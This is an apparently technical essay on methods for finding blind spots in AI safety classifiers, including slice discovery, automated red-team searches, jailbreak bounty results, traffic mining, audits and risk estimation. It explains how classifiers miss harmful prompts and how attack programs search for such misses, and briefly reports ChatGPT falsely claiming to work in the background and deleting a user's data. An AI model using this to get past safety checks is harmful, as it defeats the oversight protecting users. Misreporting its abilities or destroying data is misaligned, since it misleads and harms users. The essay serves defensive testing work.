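Slice discovery programs look for groups of similar inputs on which a model does badly ("slice" is another word for region). Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Slicing Through Bias*, describe the steps that most of these programs share. With a description and a check added at the end, the procedure for a safety classifier would be:

1. Run the classifier on harmful prompts with trusted labels.
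2. Convert each prompt to an embedding, and usually shorten the embeddings to make them easier to group.
3. Group similar prompts into clusters.
4. Rank the clusters by miss rate.
5. Read the worst clusters and describe what their prompts have in common.
6. Collect new prompts that fit the description, and test the classifier on them.

In the running example, an encoder that separates languages would put the 20 Welsh prompts in one cluster. That cluster would have a miss rate of 100% and rank first, even if nobody had thought of Welsh.

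Ranking clusters by raw miss rate favours tiny ones. If the classifier missed all three prompts in one cluster and 20 of 25 in another, the cluster of three would rank higher, at 100% against 80%. Ranking by the lower end of each miss rate's 95% interval would put the larger cluster first, at about 59% against 29%. Olesen and colleagues rank their clusters in a similar way.

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, present a program of the same name that takes the model's errors into account when it forms clusters. It measures how well an input fits cluster *j* by

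P(*j*) × P(embedding | *j*) × P(label | *j*)^γ × P(prediction | *j*)^γ.

The first factor is the cluster's share of all inputs. The others are the probabilities of seeing this embedding, this correct label and this prediction in the cluster. If γ is 0, Domino groups inputs by similarity alone. With a larger γ, it groups inputs with the same kind of error even if they are otherwise less similar. In a test with only harmful prompts, every correct label is the same, so γ would control how strongly Domino separates missed prompts from flagged ones.

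Domino also suggests a description for each cluster. It uses an encoder that places images and phrases in the same space, averages the embeddings in the cluster, and subtracts the average for the cluster's most common class. It then picks the phrase closest to the result from several thousand candidates.

To measure how well this works, Eyuboglu and colleagues created 1,235 test settings with planted slices. In some, the slice was rare in the training data. In others, many of its labels were wrong, or the model could rely on a misleading clue, like the chest drains in the X-ray example. Domino found 36% of the planted slices, and no earlier program found more than 23%. On photographs, the first name it suggested for a slice was the correct one, or a synonym, in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the kind of slice.

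Domino therefore missed almost two thirds of the slices, although every one was present in the data and matched a concept that people had already labelled. The tests used photographs, X-rays and recordings of brain activity, so the 36% success rate may not hold for text. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that such tools could give developers a false sense of security.

Slice discovery also needs enough examples from each region. A region that makes up 0.1% of harmful inputs would contribute about two prompts to a random test set of 2,000, too few to form a recognisable cluster. The test set would need about 20,000 prompts to include 20 from that region.

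### From a cluster to a correct description

A developer can't collect new training examples for "cluster 17", so somebody has to work out what the cluster represents. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether people can do this. They took photographs that an object-detection model had processed and showed groups of them to 15 computer science students. Some groups came from Domino, some from a similar program called PlaneSpot, and some were random samples of the model's errors. For each group, the students described the kind of image they thought the model did badly on.

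The researchers then looked for other images that fit each description. They found enough to check 136 of the 180 descriptions and counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on those images was at least 20 percentage points below its accuracy on that type of object.

| Source of the images | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Domino | 73% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Random errors | 35% |

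Only Domino's result was significantly better than that for randomly chosen errors. Reading a random handful of errors still led to a correct description about a third of the time.

Descriptions of groups that looked coherent were no more likely to be correct. When a student's description fitted at least 15 of the 20 images shown, it was correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions based on the two programs' groups. Three students saw each group, and all three gave the same description for only a quarter of the programs' groups. Disagreement can be useful if the tester checks each description as a separate hypothesis.

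Coherent clusters can mislead because the programs are designed to pick out errors. A program may return only the failures from a kind of input that the model usually gets right, as in the earlier example of zebras with people. Yang, Hong and colleagues (2024) point out in *What Is Wrong with My Model?* that a model that does badly on a discovered slice often doesn't do badly on the complete slice.

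Their own tool, SemSlicer, starts from a description and finds the inputs that fit it. A language model answers a question such as "Is the text related to Muslims?" for every text in a dataset, and the tester measures performance on the texts that got a yes. They tried it on 26 slices whose true members they knew. Seven of these had significantly lower accuracy than the full dataset, and SemSlicer identified all seven, with one false alarm.

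Sorting 6,000 comments cost between $0.26 and $9.56 per slice, depending on settings, compared with an estimated $432 for crowdworkers. At these prices, a tester can afford to check dozens of descriptions, including all the conflicting ones from different readers. But SemSlicer can only test an idea that somebody already has. Sorting errors also matter, as the false alarm for HateCheck texts about gay people shows. The model's accuracy was 64% on SemSlicer's version of that slice but 71% on the true slice.

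A person can also help while a program is still forming the group. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) had a program choose which comments from a toxicity dataset to have labelled as inside or outside a given group, or slice. Existing labels stood in for the person's answers. On several slices, the program reached competitive accuracy with only 2% to 10% of the available labels. Slices with a shared vocabulary, such as comments about women or Christians, were easier to identify than slices based on readers' reactions. People had defined all these slices beforehand, so the experiment shows how to identify the comments in a known slice with less labelling, but it doesn't show how to find a slice that nobody has defined.

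Olesen and colleagues carried out the full process on a classifier for atelectasis, the collapse of part of a lung. After looking at its best and worst clusters, they suspected that the classifier was reacting to cables from heart monitors, so they labelled 100 images from each cluster. Among patients without atelectasis, 95% of the images in the worst cluster showed cables, compared with 10% in the best. Among patients with the condition, the pattern reversed, with 50% in the worst and 99% in the best. This strongly suggests that the classifier treated cables as a sign of disease. Nobody had recorded the cables in advance, and the researchers had to label only a few hundred images to check the idea.

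### Searches that reward variety

A program that writes new tests isn't limited to an existing test set. But if it is rewarded only for success, it tends to repeat whatever worked, as one of the attack programs described earlier did. *Rainbow Teaming* (2024) introduced a search that avoids this by sorting tests into a grid, typically by harm category and attack style, and keeping only the strongest test so far in each cell.

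*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes how the program picks a stored test and a target cell, then has a language model rewrite the test to fit that cell. The program compares the new test with the one already in the cell and keeps the better one. A test that works in one cell often needs only small changes to work in another, so a good test in one cell can lead to good tests across the grid. With 12 topics and ten formats, the search can return up to 120 tests, each for a different combination of topic and format.

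The earlier results from Wei, Chen and colleagues, and from Damianakis and Psounis, suggest that this kind of guidance makes successful tests more varied. Neither program is a direct copy of *Rainbow Teaming*, and both experiments measured variety against a list that somebody had written.

The grid has the same limit. *Rainbow Teaming* acknowledges that its features and categories are fixed in advance, that the size of the grid restricts the number of tests, and that the search needs a lot of computation. *RainbowPlus* (2025) allows more than one test per cell. It keeps every test that scores above a threshold, filters out near-copies, and writes 20 variations at each step. But its harm categories still come from a list, adapted from Llama Guard's. A developer who used this grid to test Llama Guard would be searching categories Llama Guard's makers had already thought of.

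A grid search can still reveal an unlisted region by accident. If the winning tests in many cells are all in Welsh, someone who reads them may notice, even though language isn't one of the grid's dimensions. This is more likely when the search keeps several tests per cell. Testers should therefore read or cluster the winning tests instead of only counting the cells where an attack succeeded.

Automatic searches also depend heavily on the judge, because new prompts have no trusted labels. Suppose a program writes 1,000 prompts that are all meant to be harmful, but 100 became harmless when it reworded them. The classifier misses 2% of the 900 harmful prompts, which is 18, and correctly passes all 100 harmless ones. If the judge mistakes 20 of those 100 for harmful, the test reports 38 misses, more than half of them false. A search that keeps the tests that seem strongest will collect these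 mistakes and generate more prompts from them, so people should check the prompts it keeps before the developer trains on them.

### Attacks of a new kind

In *Automated Adversarial Discovery for Safety Classifiers*, Lal, Lahoti and colleagues (2024) measured how often programs find attacks that both succeed and are of a new kind. They used online comments labelled with five types of toxicity, such as threats and identity attacks. In each round, they held out one type and gave the programs 25 comments of other types to rewrite. A rewritten comment counted fully only if it belonged to the held-out type and Google's Perspective classifier missed it.

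| Held-out type | Method | Missed by Perspective | Of the held-out type | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity attack | Discover-Adapt | 21.6% | 26.0% | 5.0% |
| Identity attack | Polyjuice | 43.6% | 7.4% | 2.8% |
| Threat | Discover-Adapt | 21.6% | 14.0% | 2.6% |
| Threat | Polyjuice | 48.6% | 13.2% | 5.4% |

No method exceeded 6% for any type of toxicity. Polyjuice, an older rewriting program, fooled the classifier more often but usually kept to the types it started from. Discover-Adapt, the paper's own method, prompts a language model to name other kinds of toxicity, then rewrites the comment to fit one, but it sometimes only paraphrased the original.

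The figures are imprecise. Each is an average over samples of 50 comments, so 5% is only two or three comments per sample. A language model decided whether a comment belonged to the held-out type, and it was right 76% to 86% of the time on balanced samples, so some of the apparent discoveries are probably labelling errors. For example, it labelled 34% of one method's comments as obscene, which is hard to believe because that method only replaced words with synonyms.

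The task was also easier than finding a real blind spot. Threats and identity attacks were new only compared with the 25 starting comments, and the language model was trained on much of the internet, where both are common. A type of harm that was rare or absent in the training data would presumably be harder to find.

Attack programs have improved since 2024, but mainly at searching among known techniques. AutoPI succeeded with most of its listed techniques against one open model, but that doesn't show how often a program would find an unlisted one. A test like the one by Lal and colleagues, with a whole class of techniques hidden from the program, would measure this better.

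### Confident errors

An older line of research looks for "unknown unknowns", inputs that a model gets wrong with high confidence. For a safety classifier with a threshold of 0.5, an example is a harmful request that scores 0.02. Developers often send requests with borderline scores to human reviewers because errors are common in that range, but a reviewer who sees only requests scoring from 0.4 to 0.5 will never see this one, and lowering the threshold to 0.4 won't catch it.

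In *Beat the Machine*, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost (2015) set up a game that, like a modern bug bounty, paid people to find errors. Players looked for web pages that a classifier got wrong, and earned more when the classifier had been more confident. People can draw on anything they know, so they aren't confined to a dataset, but they look in places that occur to them and tend to repeat a trick that has earned them money.

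*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2017) describes a method that starts with a pool of unlabelled inputs and divides those the model is confident about into groups with similar features. A person labels a few inputs from each group, and the method gradually shifts more of the labelling budget to groups where errors turn up. The person doesn't need to guess where the errors are, but the method can only find errors on inputs in the pool.

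If the search counts every error equally, it will keep returning to the first rich group it finds. In *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, Bansal and Weld (2018) object that the resulting list gives an incomplete picture of a model's weaknesses. They reward a set of errors for how well it represents the inputs that the model is expected to receive. A simple utility of this kind is

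*U*(*S*) = Σₓ max over *s* in *S* of sim(*x*, *s*),

where *S* is the set of errors found so far, *x* runs over a sample of expected inputs, and sim is a similarity between 0 and 1. Each expected input contributes its similarity to the nearest known error.

Suppose the sample has 1,000 harmful requests, including 50 in Welsh and 20 written as legal contracts. For simplicity, let the similarity be 1 for two requests from the same region and 0 otherwise. Ten errors in Welsh have a utility of 50, the same as one error in Welsh. One error in Welsh and one in a contract have a utility of 70, although a plain count of errors would rank the ten Welsh errors higher. After the first Welsh error, the search can increase the utility only by finding errors in other regions.

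This is a sensible reward for exploration, but it counts one error as evidence about every request that resembles it. The Welsh error counts for all 50 Welsh requests even if the classifier catches the other 49. The tester still has to collect more Welsh prompts to find out whether the error is a blind spot or an isolated miss.

### Clues in real use

Real users send requests that no test writer would think of. A developer with access to this traffic can look for unusual requests or for signs that a conversation went wrong.

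Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, describe a system at the Chinese company Sangfor that looks for harmful topics missing from a guardrail's training data. It embeds each live conversation and calculates a novelty score, the average cosine distance to the ten most similar training examples:

*s*(*x*) = (1/10) × Σ (1 − cos(*x*, *x*′)).

The system keeps a conversation if it scores above the 99th percentile of the scores that training examples get when compared with one another. It then clusters these conversations and passes any cluster of at least 30 to the company's security team, who decide whether it is a new kind of harm, a harmless change in what people ask, or noise.

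The distance has to reflect meaning, because harmful requests on a new topic can look ordinary. A competing system that reacts to unusual-looking prompts never raised an alert for two of the three new categories in the paper. On a test set built mostly from customer traffic, the original guardrail caught only 42.6% of requests for help with gambling. Several of the researchers work for Sangfor, so the results and definitions of harm are the company's own.

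Ming and colleagues say that even with this system, developers learn of such gaps mainly from customers. A bank, for instance, might complain that the guardrail lets gambling requests through. So whatever automatic searches developers run, they also need to give customers an easy way to report misses.

Requiring 30 conversations per cluster filters out noise but delays the discovery of rare regions. The service in the running example receives a million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. If one of those 100 is in Welsh each day, the Welsh cluster will take a month to reach 30. Meanwhile, about 10,000 ordinary requests a day would score above the threshold if live traffic resembled the training data. The novelty score may also miss the Welsh gap completely. If the encoder places translations close together, a Welsh request would get a low novelty score because its English equivalent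 is in the training data.

*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI's reasoning models search ChatGPT conversations for users whose mood worsens, assess whether ChatGPT did something wrong, and group the problems they find. Nobody tells the models which problems to expect. They found cases of ChatGPT promising to work in the background, which it couldn't do, and writing code that deleted a user's data.

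Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain a violation of OpenAI's written rules for its models. Reading those conversations is a modest improvement over reading at random. If 1% of other conversations contain a violation, a reviewer would find about 10 violations in 1,000 of them and about 20 in 1,000 conversations where the user's mood worsened.

The method looks for bad behaviour by the assistant. User frustration would probably be a poor clue to a safety classifier's misses, because someone who asks for something harmful and gets it has no reason to be upset. In one of Sheahan's examples, ChatGPT helped a user write messages asking another person for a gift card, possibly as part of a scam. The search found the conversation only because the messages themselves expressed distress, and Sheahan calls this "a fortunate catch". Frustration may even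 be a sign that the classifier worked, since users are more likely to complain when their harmful requests are blocked than when they get through.

OpenAI searched only conversations from users whose settings let the company use their data to improve its models. This is a reasonable privacy limit, but people planning harm can turn that setting off.

### Auditing unflagged traffic

A random audit doesn't require reviewers to choose a clue. They draw requests at random from those the classifier did not flag, so every missed request has the same chance of selection. This is difficult because harmful requests are rare.

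Suppose 1 in 10,000 unflagged requests is harmful. Reviewers who read 10,000 of them will find one on average, with a 37% chance of finding none. Reading them takes 167 hours at a minute each. To collect 20 misses, enough to start seeing what they have in common, reviewers would need to read about 200,000 requests.

The odds are much worse in the running example. The classifier catches 98 of the day's 100 harmful requests, so only two remain among about 995,000 unflagged ones. An audit of 10,000 unflagged requests would have a 2% chance of finding at least one of the two.

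The developer therefore has to steer the sample towards requests that are more likely to be harmful. One way is to have a judge model screen all the requests first. Suppose there are a million unflagged requests, 100 of them harmful, and the judge catches 90% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. It will pass about 10,090 requests to the reviewers, including 90 harmful ones, whereas a random sample of that size would contain about one.

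But the ten that the judge missed never reach a reviewer, and if they are all in Welsh, the audit will miss the same region as the classifier. Every other way of steering has a similar gap:

- Reading requests that scored just below the threshold leaves out confident errors.
- Reading requests that contain particular words leaves out languages and topics that nobody put on the word list.
- Reading unflagged requests from accounts with earlier flags can catch attackers who failed several times before they got through, but not a Welsh speaker whose first request succeeded.

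A developer can reduce this problem by combining several clues and keeping part of the budget for reading requests at random. Random reading is useful mainly because it can find a region that every clue misses. It will seldom find anything, and it gives a poor estimate of the total number of harmful requests. If reviewers read 1,000 of a million requests at random and find one that is harmful, they would estimate a total of 1,000, ten times the true number in this example.

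### Choosing between the methods

| Method | Data needed | Dependence on a judge | Regions it can find | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slice discovery | A large test set with trusted labels | Low, if people labelled the prompts | Unnamed regions with enough prompts in the test set | Labels and checks on new prompts |
| Search that rewards variety | A grid of input types and many queries to the classifier | High, because new prompts have no labels | Weak cells in the grid, and sometimes an unlisted pattern among the winners | Computation and human checks |
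| Search for confident errors | A pool of inputs, or people to look for them | Low, if people check each error | Regions in the pool, or ones that the searchers think of | Labels or payments |
| Mining real use | Conversations and a clue to follow | Usually high | Regions that people already use and that set off the clue | Computation, review and loss of privacy |
| Random audit | Unflagged traffic | Low, if people do the reading | Any region in the traffic, if it is common enough | A very large amount of reading |

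A developer who already has a labelled test set should probably start with slice discovery, because the classifier's results are already there and clustering a few thousand prompts takes little computation. Traffic is the better place to look when real users differ greatly from the people who wrote the tests. But a new product has no traffic, and existing traffic won't contain a kind of misuse that nobody has tried yet. In those cases, people or programs have to invent the requests.

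Using several methods helps only if they don't share gaps. A developer might cluster a public prompt set, run a grid search with the harm categories from that set, and audit traffic with a judge trained on the same data. All three searches could miss Welsh because they depend on the same prompt set. It would be better to have people outside the team choose some of the prompts and clues, including a few people who speak the languages of the product's users.

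## What a test with no misses can prove

Suppose the developer in the running example retrains the classifier on Welsh and tests it on 2,000 new harmful prompts. The classifier flags every one. The table lists three claims the developer could make about this result, and each claim depends on everything in the rows above it.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The test found no misses | Correct labels and complete records |
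| Misses are rare among inputs like those in the test | A random sample of independent cases from a stated population |
| The classifier has no blind spot | A result for every region of harmful inputs, including regions that nobody has listed |

Even the claim that the test found no misses can be wrong. In Anthropic's 2025 bounty, one report seemed to show a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues traced it to a programming error that let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. Harmful text got out even though the classifier had worked correctly, so a log of its decisions would have shown no miss.

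If the 2,000 prompts are a random sample, the zero-miss formula used for strata gives a 95% upper bound of 0.15% on the miss rate. For a service that receives 100 harmful requests a day, that allows up to 55 misses a year.

The overall miss rate is a weighted average of the miss rates in each region, so the bound also limits the size of a blind spot. A region with 1% of the harmful inputs can have a miss rate of at most 15%, and one with 0.3% can have at most 50%. These limits apply to all regions at once, without a Bonferroni correction, because they follow from a single overall bound. But the classifier could miss everything in a region with 0.1% of the inputs, and the bound doesn't cover inputs that the sampling could never produce.

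A random sample therefore cannot rule out a blind spot. Developers and researchers have tried to get closer by reporting how hard people searched, estimating how much they missed, forecasting failures at a larger scale, and proving that a classifier flags every input in some region.

### Red-team hours as evidence

Sharma and colleagues chose 405 bounty participants from 800 applicants, and about 183 took an active part. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417). The estimate comes from usage logs adjusted with participants' self-reported hours, which may make it too high. The task was to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

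The bounty found misses but no universal jailbreak. Nine reports included answers to more than six questions at that standard. Participants answered the easiest question in over 30 reports and the hardest in four, so protection varied a lot even within one subject. Sharma and colleagues think many of the high-scoring answers were less useful than their scores suggest, because participants had learned to exploit the automatic grading.

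They count universal jailbreaks because a person without training would need reliable help with almost every step of a long process. In their simplified model, an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, so the chance of getting one at all ten steps of a process is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. This assumes that the steps are independent. But if all ten fall within a classifier's blind spot, an attacker who gets one answer will probably get the others too.

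None of the 183 active participants found a universal jailbreak. If each counts as one independent attempt, the upper bound on the chance that another similar participant would succeed is 1.6%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a second bounty of the same size would have a 95% chance of finding a universal jailbreak. Counting hours instead of people gives a much smaller bound, about 0.06% per hour, but at that rate a repeat of the same length would still have a 95% chance of finding one.

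That is the worst case consistent with the data. Someone who began by treating every success rate as equally likely would put the chance that a repeat test also has no misses at about 50%, which is still too low to justify expecting another clean result.

Cunningham and colleagues ran further bounties on four later systems, with eight questions. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew answers to more than five of the eight, with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

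| System | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Rate per 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 |
| Two-stage exchange classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 |

The system with separate classifiers had the same design as the 2025 prototype, but four of the 13 attacks on it got answers to all eight questions. The people who found these attacks reported spending an average of 27 hours on each, which leaves out the time of everyone who found nothing. The prototype had refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, while this system refused 0.073%. The prototype's clean result did not carry over to a version that a company could sell.

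Whether a test finds a miss also depends on who is searching. Participants in the bounty on the two-stage system found no universal jailbreak in 569,000 queries. Experts working outside the bounty found some, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools. The UK AI Security Institute later reported an automated attack that succeeded against Anthropic's earlier Constitutional Classifiers.

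Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version and found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. Its vulnerability rate was the lowest of the four systems, but that rate is based on a single vulnerability. At the rate for separate classifiers, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The final version is probably better, but the bounty alone isn't enough to show that.

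For the last two systems, Cunningham and colleagues also raised the top reward to $35,000, gave participants sample questions with grading criteria, and replaced four of the eight questions. The larger reward and the sample questions should make attacks easier to find, which makes the low counts more impressive, but the new questions could have made the task either easier or harder.

Hours are a poor unit for comparing such tests, because a beginner typing prompts for an hour counts the same as an expert running an automated search for an hour. A developer who reports hours should also report the participants' skills, their tools and what they had to achieve to be paid.

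### Estimating what remains unfound

Software testers have a similar problem with fuzzing, in which they run a program on huge numbers of machine-generated inputs to see whether any crash it. A week without a crash doesn't prove that the program has no bugs. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies to fuzzing the methods that ecologists use to estimate how many species they haven't seen yet.

The aim is to estimate the residual risk. In fuzzing, this is the probability that the next input reveals a bug when testing has found none so far. For a safety classifier, it is the remaining chance of misses after a test has found none, or after the developer has fixed the ones the test found.

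The Good-Turing estimator, which The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* introduces with the story of Alan Turing and the Enigma cipher machine, uses the types that a test has seen exactly once:

probability that the next input is of a new type ≈ (types seen once) / (inputs so far).

This works because any one of the inputs could have come last. It would then have been of a new type only if no other input shared its type. The share of inputs for which this is true is the number of types seen exactly once divided by the number of inputs.

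Suppose a red team has got 400 harmful prompts past a classifier and sorted them by type of failure, and 12 types occurred exactly once. The next successful prompt has about a 3% chance (12/400) of showing a new type. If 2% of attempts succeed, the chance per attempt is about one in 1,700.

The 3% could represent one common type that the team has missed by bad luck or hundreds of rare ones. A related estimator, Chao1, gives a rough number of unseen types:

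unseen types ≈ (types seen once)² / (2 × types seen twice).

If six types occurred twice, the estimate is 12² / (2 × 6), or 12 unseen types. Together they would account for 3% of successes, or about 0.25% each on average.

Böhme tried both estimators on a program that reads image files. An input's type was its path through the program's code, combined with whether the program crashed. After 12 hours, the fuzzer had run 63.6 million inputs and seen 447 paths exactly once, which gives an estimated probability of about 7 in a million that the next input would take a new path. After 24 hours, the estimate was about 0.8 in a million. A new kind of crash would also count as a new path, so these figures are estimated upper limits on the probability of finding one. The fuzzer found no crashes in a week.

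The estimated number of paths was less accurate at first. At 12 hours the fuzzer had found 4,944 paths, and the Chao1 estimate was that about 1,427 more remained, for a total of about 6,370. After a week it had found 5,392, and the estimated total had fallen to 5,408. The early estimate was about 18% too high.

When a classifier test has no misses, a Good-Turing estimate of untested prompt types depends on how finely the testers divide the types, as coverage figures do. If the developer sorted the 2,000 prompts into narrow types and 12 of those types occurred once, the estimated chance that the next prompt belongs to an untested type would be 0.6%. If the developer used 12 broad topics instead, every topic would occur many times and the estimate would be zero. The classifier and prompts are the same in both cases, and the true miss rate could still be as high as 0.15%.

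### When the search changes

Good-Turing assumes that the next input comes from the same source as the earlier ones. Red-team testing rarely meets this assumption, because testers try more of whatever works and move on when it stops working.

In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found that the standard estimators substantially underestimate the risk when the search adapts, so a tester who relied on them would stop too early. In an earlier, preliminary study of six programs, Böhme had found that the estimators performed reasonably well even with a fuzzer that learned from its results. People probably adapt more than fuzzers do, so the 2021 result is the safer guide for red teams.

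Good-Turing can also overestimate when many new things arrive together. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) gives an invented example in which the hundredth run enters a rarely used part of a program and reaches about 1,000 pieces of code for the first time. The number of pieces seen only once jumps from 4 to 1,021, and the estimate becomes 1,021/100, or 10.21, which is impossible for a probability. Lee and Böhme instead count the runs that contain at least one piece seen only once. Three of the 100 runs do, so the estimate is 3%.

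On eight real programs, this method had a median error one fifth as large as Good-Turing's. A red team has the same problem if one prompt can show several types of failure. If the 12 types seen once came from only five prompts, the better estimate would be 5/400, or about 1.3%.

An overestimate wastes testing time, while an underestimate can lead a developer to release a classifier too early. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that even a correct estimate covers only an attacker with similar or fewer resources and a tool no more efficient than the tester's. An attacker with a better tool searches different inputs, or the same inputs with different odds.

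### Comparing two teams' findings

Capture-recapture, another method from ecology, uses the overlap between two searches. Suppose one red team finds 20 blind spots in a classifier, another finds 15, and ten are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's 20. If it also found half of all the blind spots, its 15 are half of the total:

estimated total = 20 × 15 / 10 = 30.

The teams have found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different blind spots, so the estimate is that five remain.

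With an overlap of only ten, chance alone gives the total a rough 95% interval from the 25 already found to about 36. The method also assumes that the teams work independently, that every blind spot is equally easy to find, and that the classifier doesn't change between the searches. The two teams must also agree on what counts as one blind spot, or they won't recognise when they have both found the same one.

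Unequal difficulty usually makes the estimate too low, because both teams tend to find the same easy blind spots. Suppose a classifier has 20 easy blind spots and 40 hard ones, and each team has a 70% chance of finding each easy one and a 10% chance of finding each hard one. On average, each team finds 18, and about ten of those are found by both. The estimate is then about 32, but the true total is 60. The developer would expect about six undiscovered blind spots when there are about 34.

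Teams that read the same papers and use the same attack programs will also find too many of the same blind spots, which lowers the estimate further. If they divide the work so that one tests languages and the other tests formats, they will find too few of the same blind spots, and the estimate will be too high. With three blind spots in common instead of ten, the estimate would be 100. Red teams have often learned from the same published attacks, so an underestimate seems more likely.

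Capture-recapture is most useful as a warning. If two capable teams find 20 and 15 blind spots with hardly any in common, many more probably remain. A large overlap is weaker evidence that few remain, for the reasons above. If neither team finds anything, the formula becomes 0 × 0 / 0 and gives no estimate.

### Forecasting failures at a larger scale

A language model may behave well in a test of a thousand queries and still fail when it receives a million. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict such failures. They used the fact that a model's answers to the same query vary, so a query it usually refuses may still draw a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries.

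They call the chance that a query produces a given behaviour the query's elicitation probability. They measured it for every query in a small test, either by collecting many answers or by reading the probability of a particular answer from the model. They then extrapolated from the ten highest probabilities to the highest they would expect among many more queries.

The extrapolation uses a pattern from extreme value statistics. Let *Q*(*n*) be the probability level that only one query in *n* reaches or exceeds. When *n* is large, −ln *Q*(*n*) tends to shrink by the same factor each time *n* grows tenfold. In the invented example below, −ln *Q*(*n*) halves each time.

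| Queries, *n* | −ln *Q*(*n*) | *Q*(*n*) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 0.03% | Measured |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1.8% | Measured |
| 10,000 | 2 | 13.5% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 | 37% | Forecast |

A test with one answer to each of 1,000 queries would probably have no failures, because even the worst query would fail less than 2% of the time. But the forecast for a service with 100,000 such queries is that at least one will fail more than a third of the time.

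Jones and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic's Claude models, with machine-written queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over all the test sizes they tried, 72% were that close. The average error was about 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50, so the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of more than 1,000 on average, although most of the probabilities were tiny.

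The forecasts were too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the queries instead of the ten worst, was too low 72% of the time. A smaller and more realistic experiment checked whole answers for a key word. In that experiment, the forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the worst query would succeed in more than half of its tries.

The forecasts are precise enough to warn a developer that failures may appear after a clean test, but not to certify that they won't. The method also assumes that later queries come from the same source as the test queries and that attackers don't adapt. Jones and colleagues acknowledge both limits. They also never forecast for more than 1,000 times as many queries as they tested, because checking a forecast for billions of queries would cost too much.

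The experiments studied what models write and did not measure what classifiers miss. A classifier normally gives the same prompt the same score every time, so a prompt's elicitation probability is either 0 or 1. A developer could instead try extrapolating from the lowest scores among harmful prompts. If the lowest score is 0.9 among 100 prompts and 0.7 among 1,000, a larger set may well contain a prompt that scores below a threshold of 0.5, which the classifier would miss.

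Jones and colleagues didn't test that variant, and it would give no warning of errors the classifier makes with high confidence. For example, if English prompts all score above 0.9 and Welsh ones score 0.02, the lowest English scores don't indicate how the classifier will score Welsh prompts.

### Proving that a region has no misses

A mathematical proof could in principle cover every input in a region, including inputs nobody has tried. *Beyond Red-Teaming*, from May 2026, attempts such proofs for safety classifiers. Defining a region of harmful texts is difficult because nobody can write down exactly which strings of words are harmful. The paper therefore works with the list of numbers a classifier computes for a text just before its final step.

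The final step multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and converts the total *z* to a score between 0 and 1. A higher *z* always gives a higher score. The paper runs known harmful texts through the classifier and encloses their lists of numbers in a box, which sets a lowest and a highest value for each position. If the lowest score in the box is above the threshold, the classifier will flag every text whose numbers fall inside the box.

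Finding the lowest score takes very little computation. For each position, the lowest contribution comes from the smallest value if the weight is positive and from the largest if it is negative:

*z*_min = Σ min(*w*ᵢ*l*ᵢ, *w*ᵢ*u*ᵢ) + *b*,

where *w*ᵢ is the weight, *l*ᵢ and *u*ᵢ are the lowest and highest values in the box, and *b* is the bias.

A toy classifier represents each text as two numbers, which it weights by 2 and −1, with a bias of 0. It flags a text if the weighted sum *z* is above 0, which corresponds to a score above 0.5. Two known harmful texts have the numbers (1, 0) and (3, 4). The smallest box around them runs from 1 to 3 in the first position and from 0 to 4 in the second.

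| Point | Calculation | *z* | Score | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful text (1, 0) | 2 × 1 − 0 | 2 | 0.88 | Yes |
| Harmful text (3, 4) | 2 × 3 − 4 | 2 | 0.88 | Yes |
| Worst corner (1, 4) | 2 × 1 − 4 | −2 | 0.12 | No |

The classifier catches both harmful texts, but the proof fails for the box because of the corner at (1, 4). That corner may correspond to a harmful text or to no text at all. If the bias were 3 instead of 0, the worst corner would have a *z* of 1 and the proof would succeed for the whole box.

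*Beyond Red-Teaming* applies this to three classifiers built on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B. It builds the boxes from 10,000 records labelled as toxic and rotates each box to fit the records more tightly. All three classifiers failed, both with one large box and with several smaller ones. The paper gives a single result for each set of smaller boxes, so it doesn't show whether every box in the set failed.

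| Classifier | Recall on 100 harmful test records | Threshold | Lowest score among the 10,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86% | 0.48 | 0.070 |
| GPT-2 | 85% | 0.37 | 0.002 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 0.80 | 0.003 |

The last column shows that the single boxes were bound to fail. Each was built around at least one harmful record that the classifier already missed, and a box that contains a miss can't pass. The paper fairly cites these records as evidence that the failures are real and not just empty corners of the boxes. But this also means that ordinary scoring of the 10,000 records had already found the problem without a proof.

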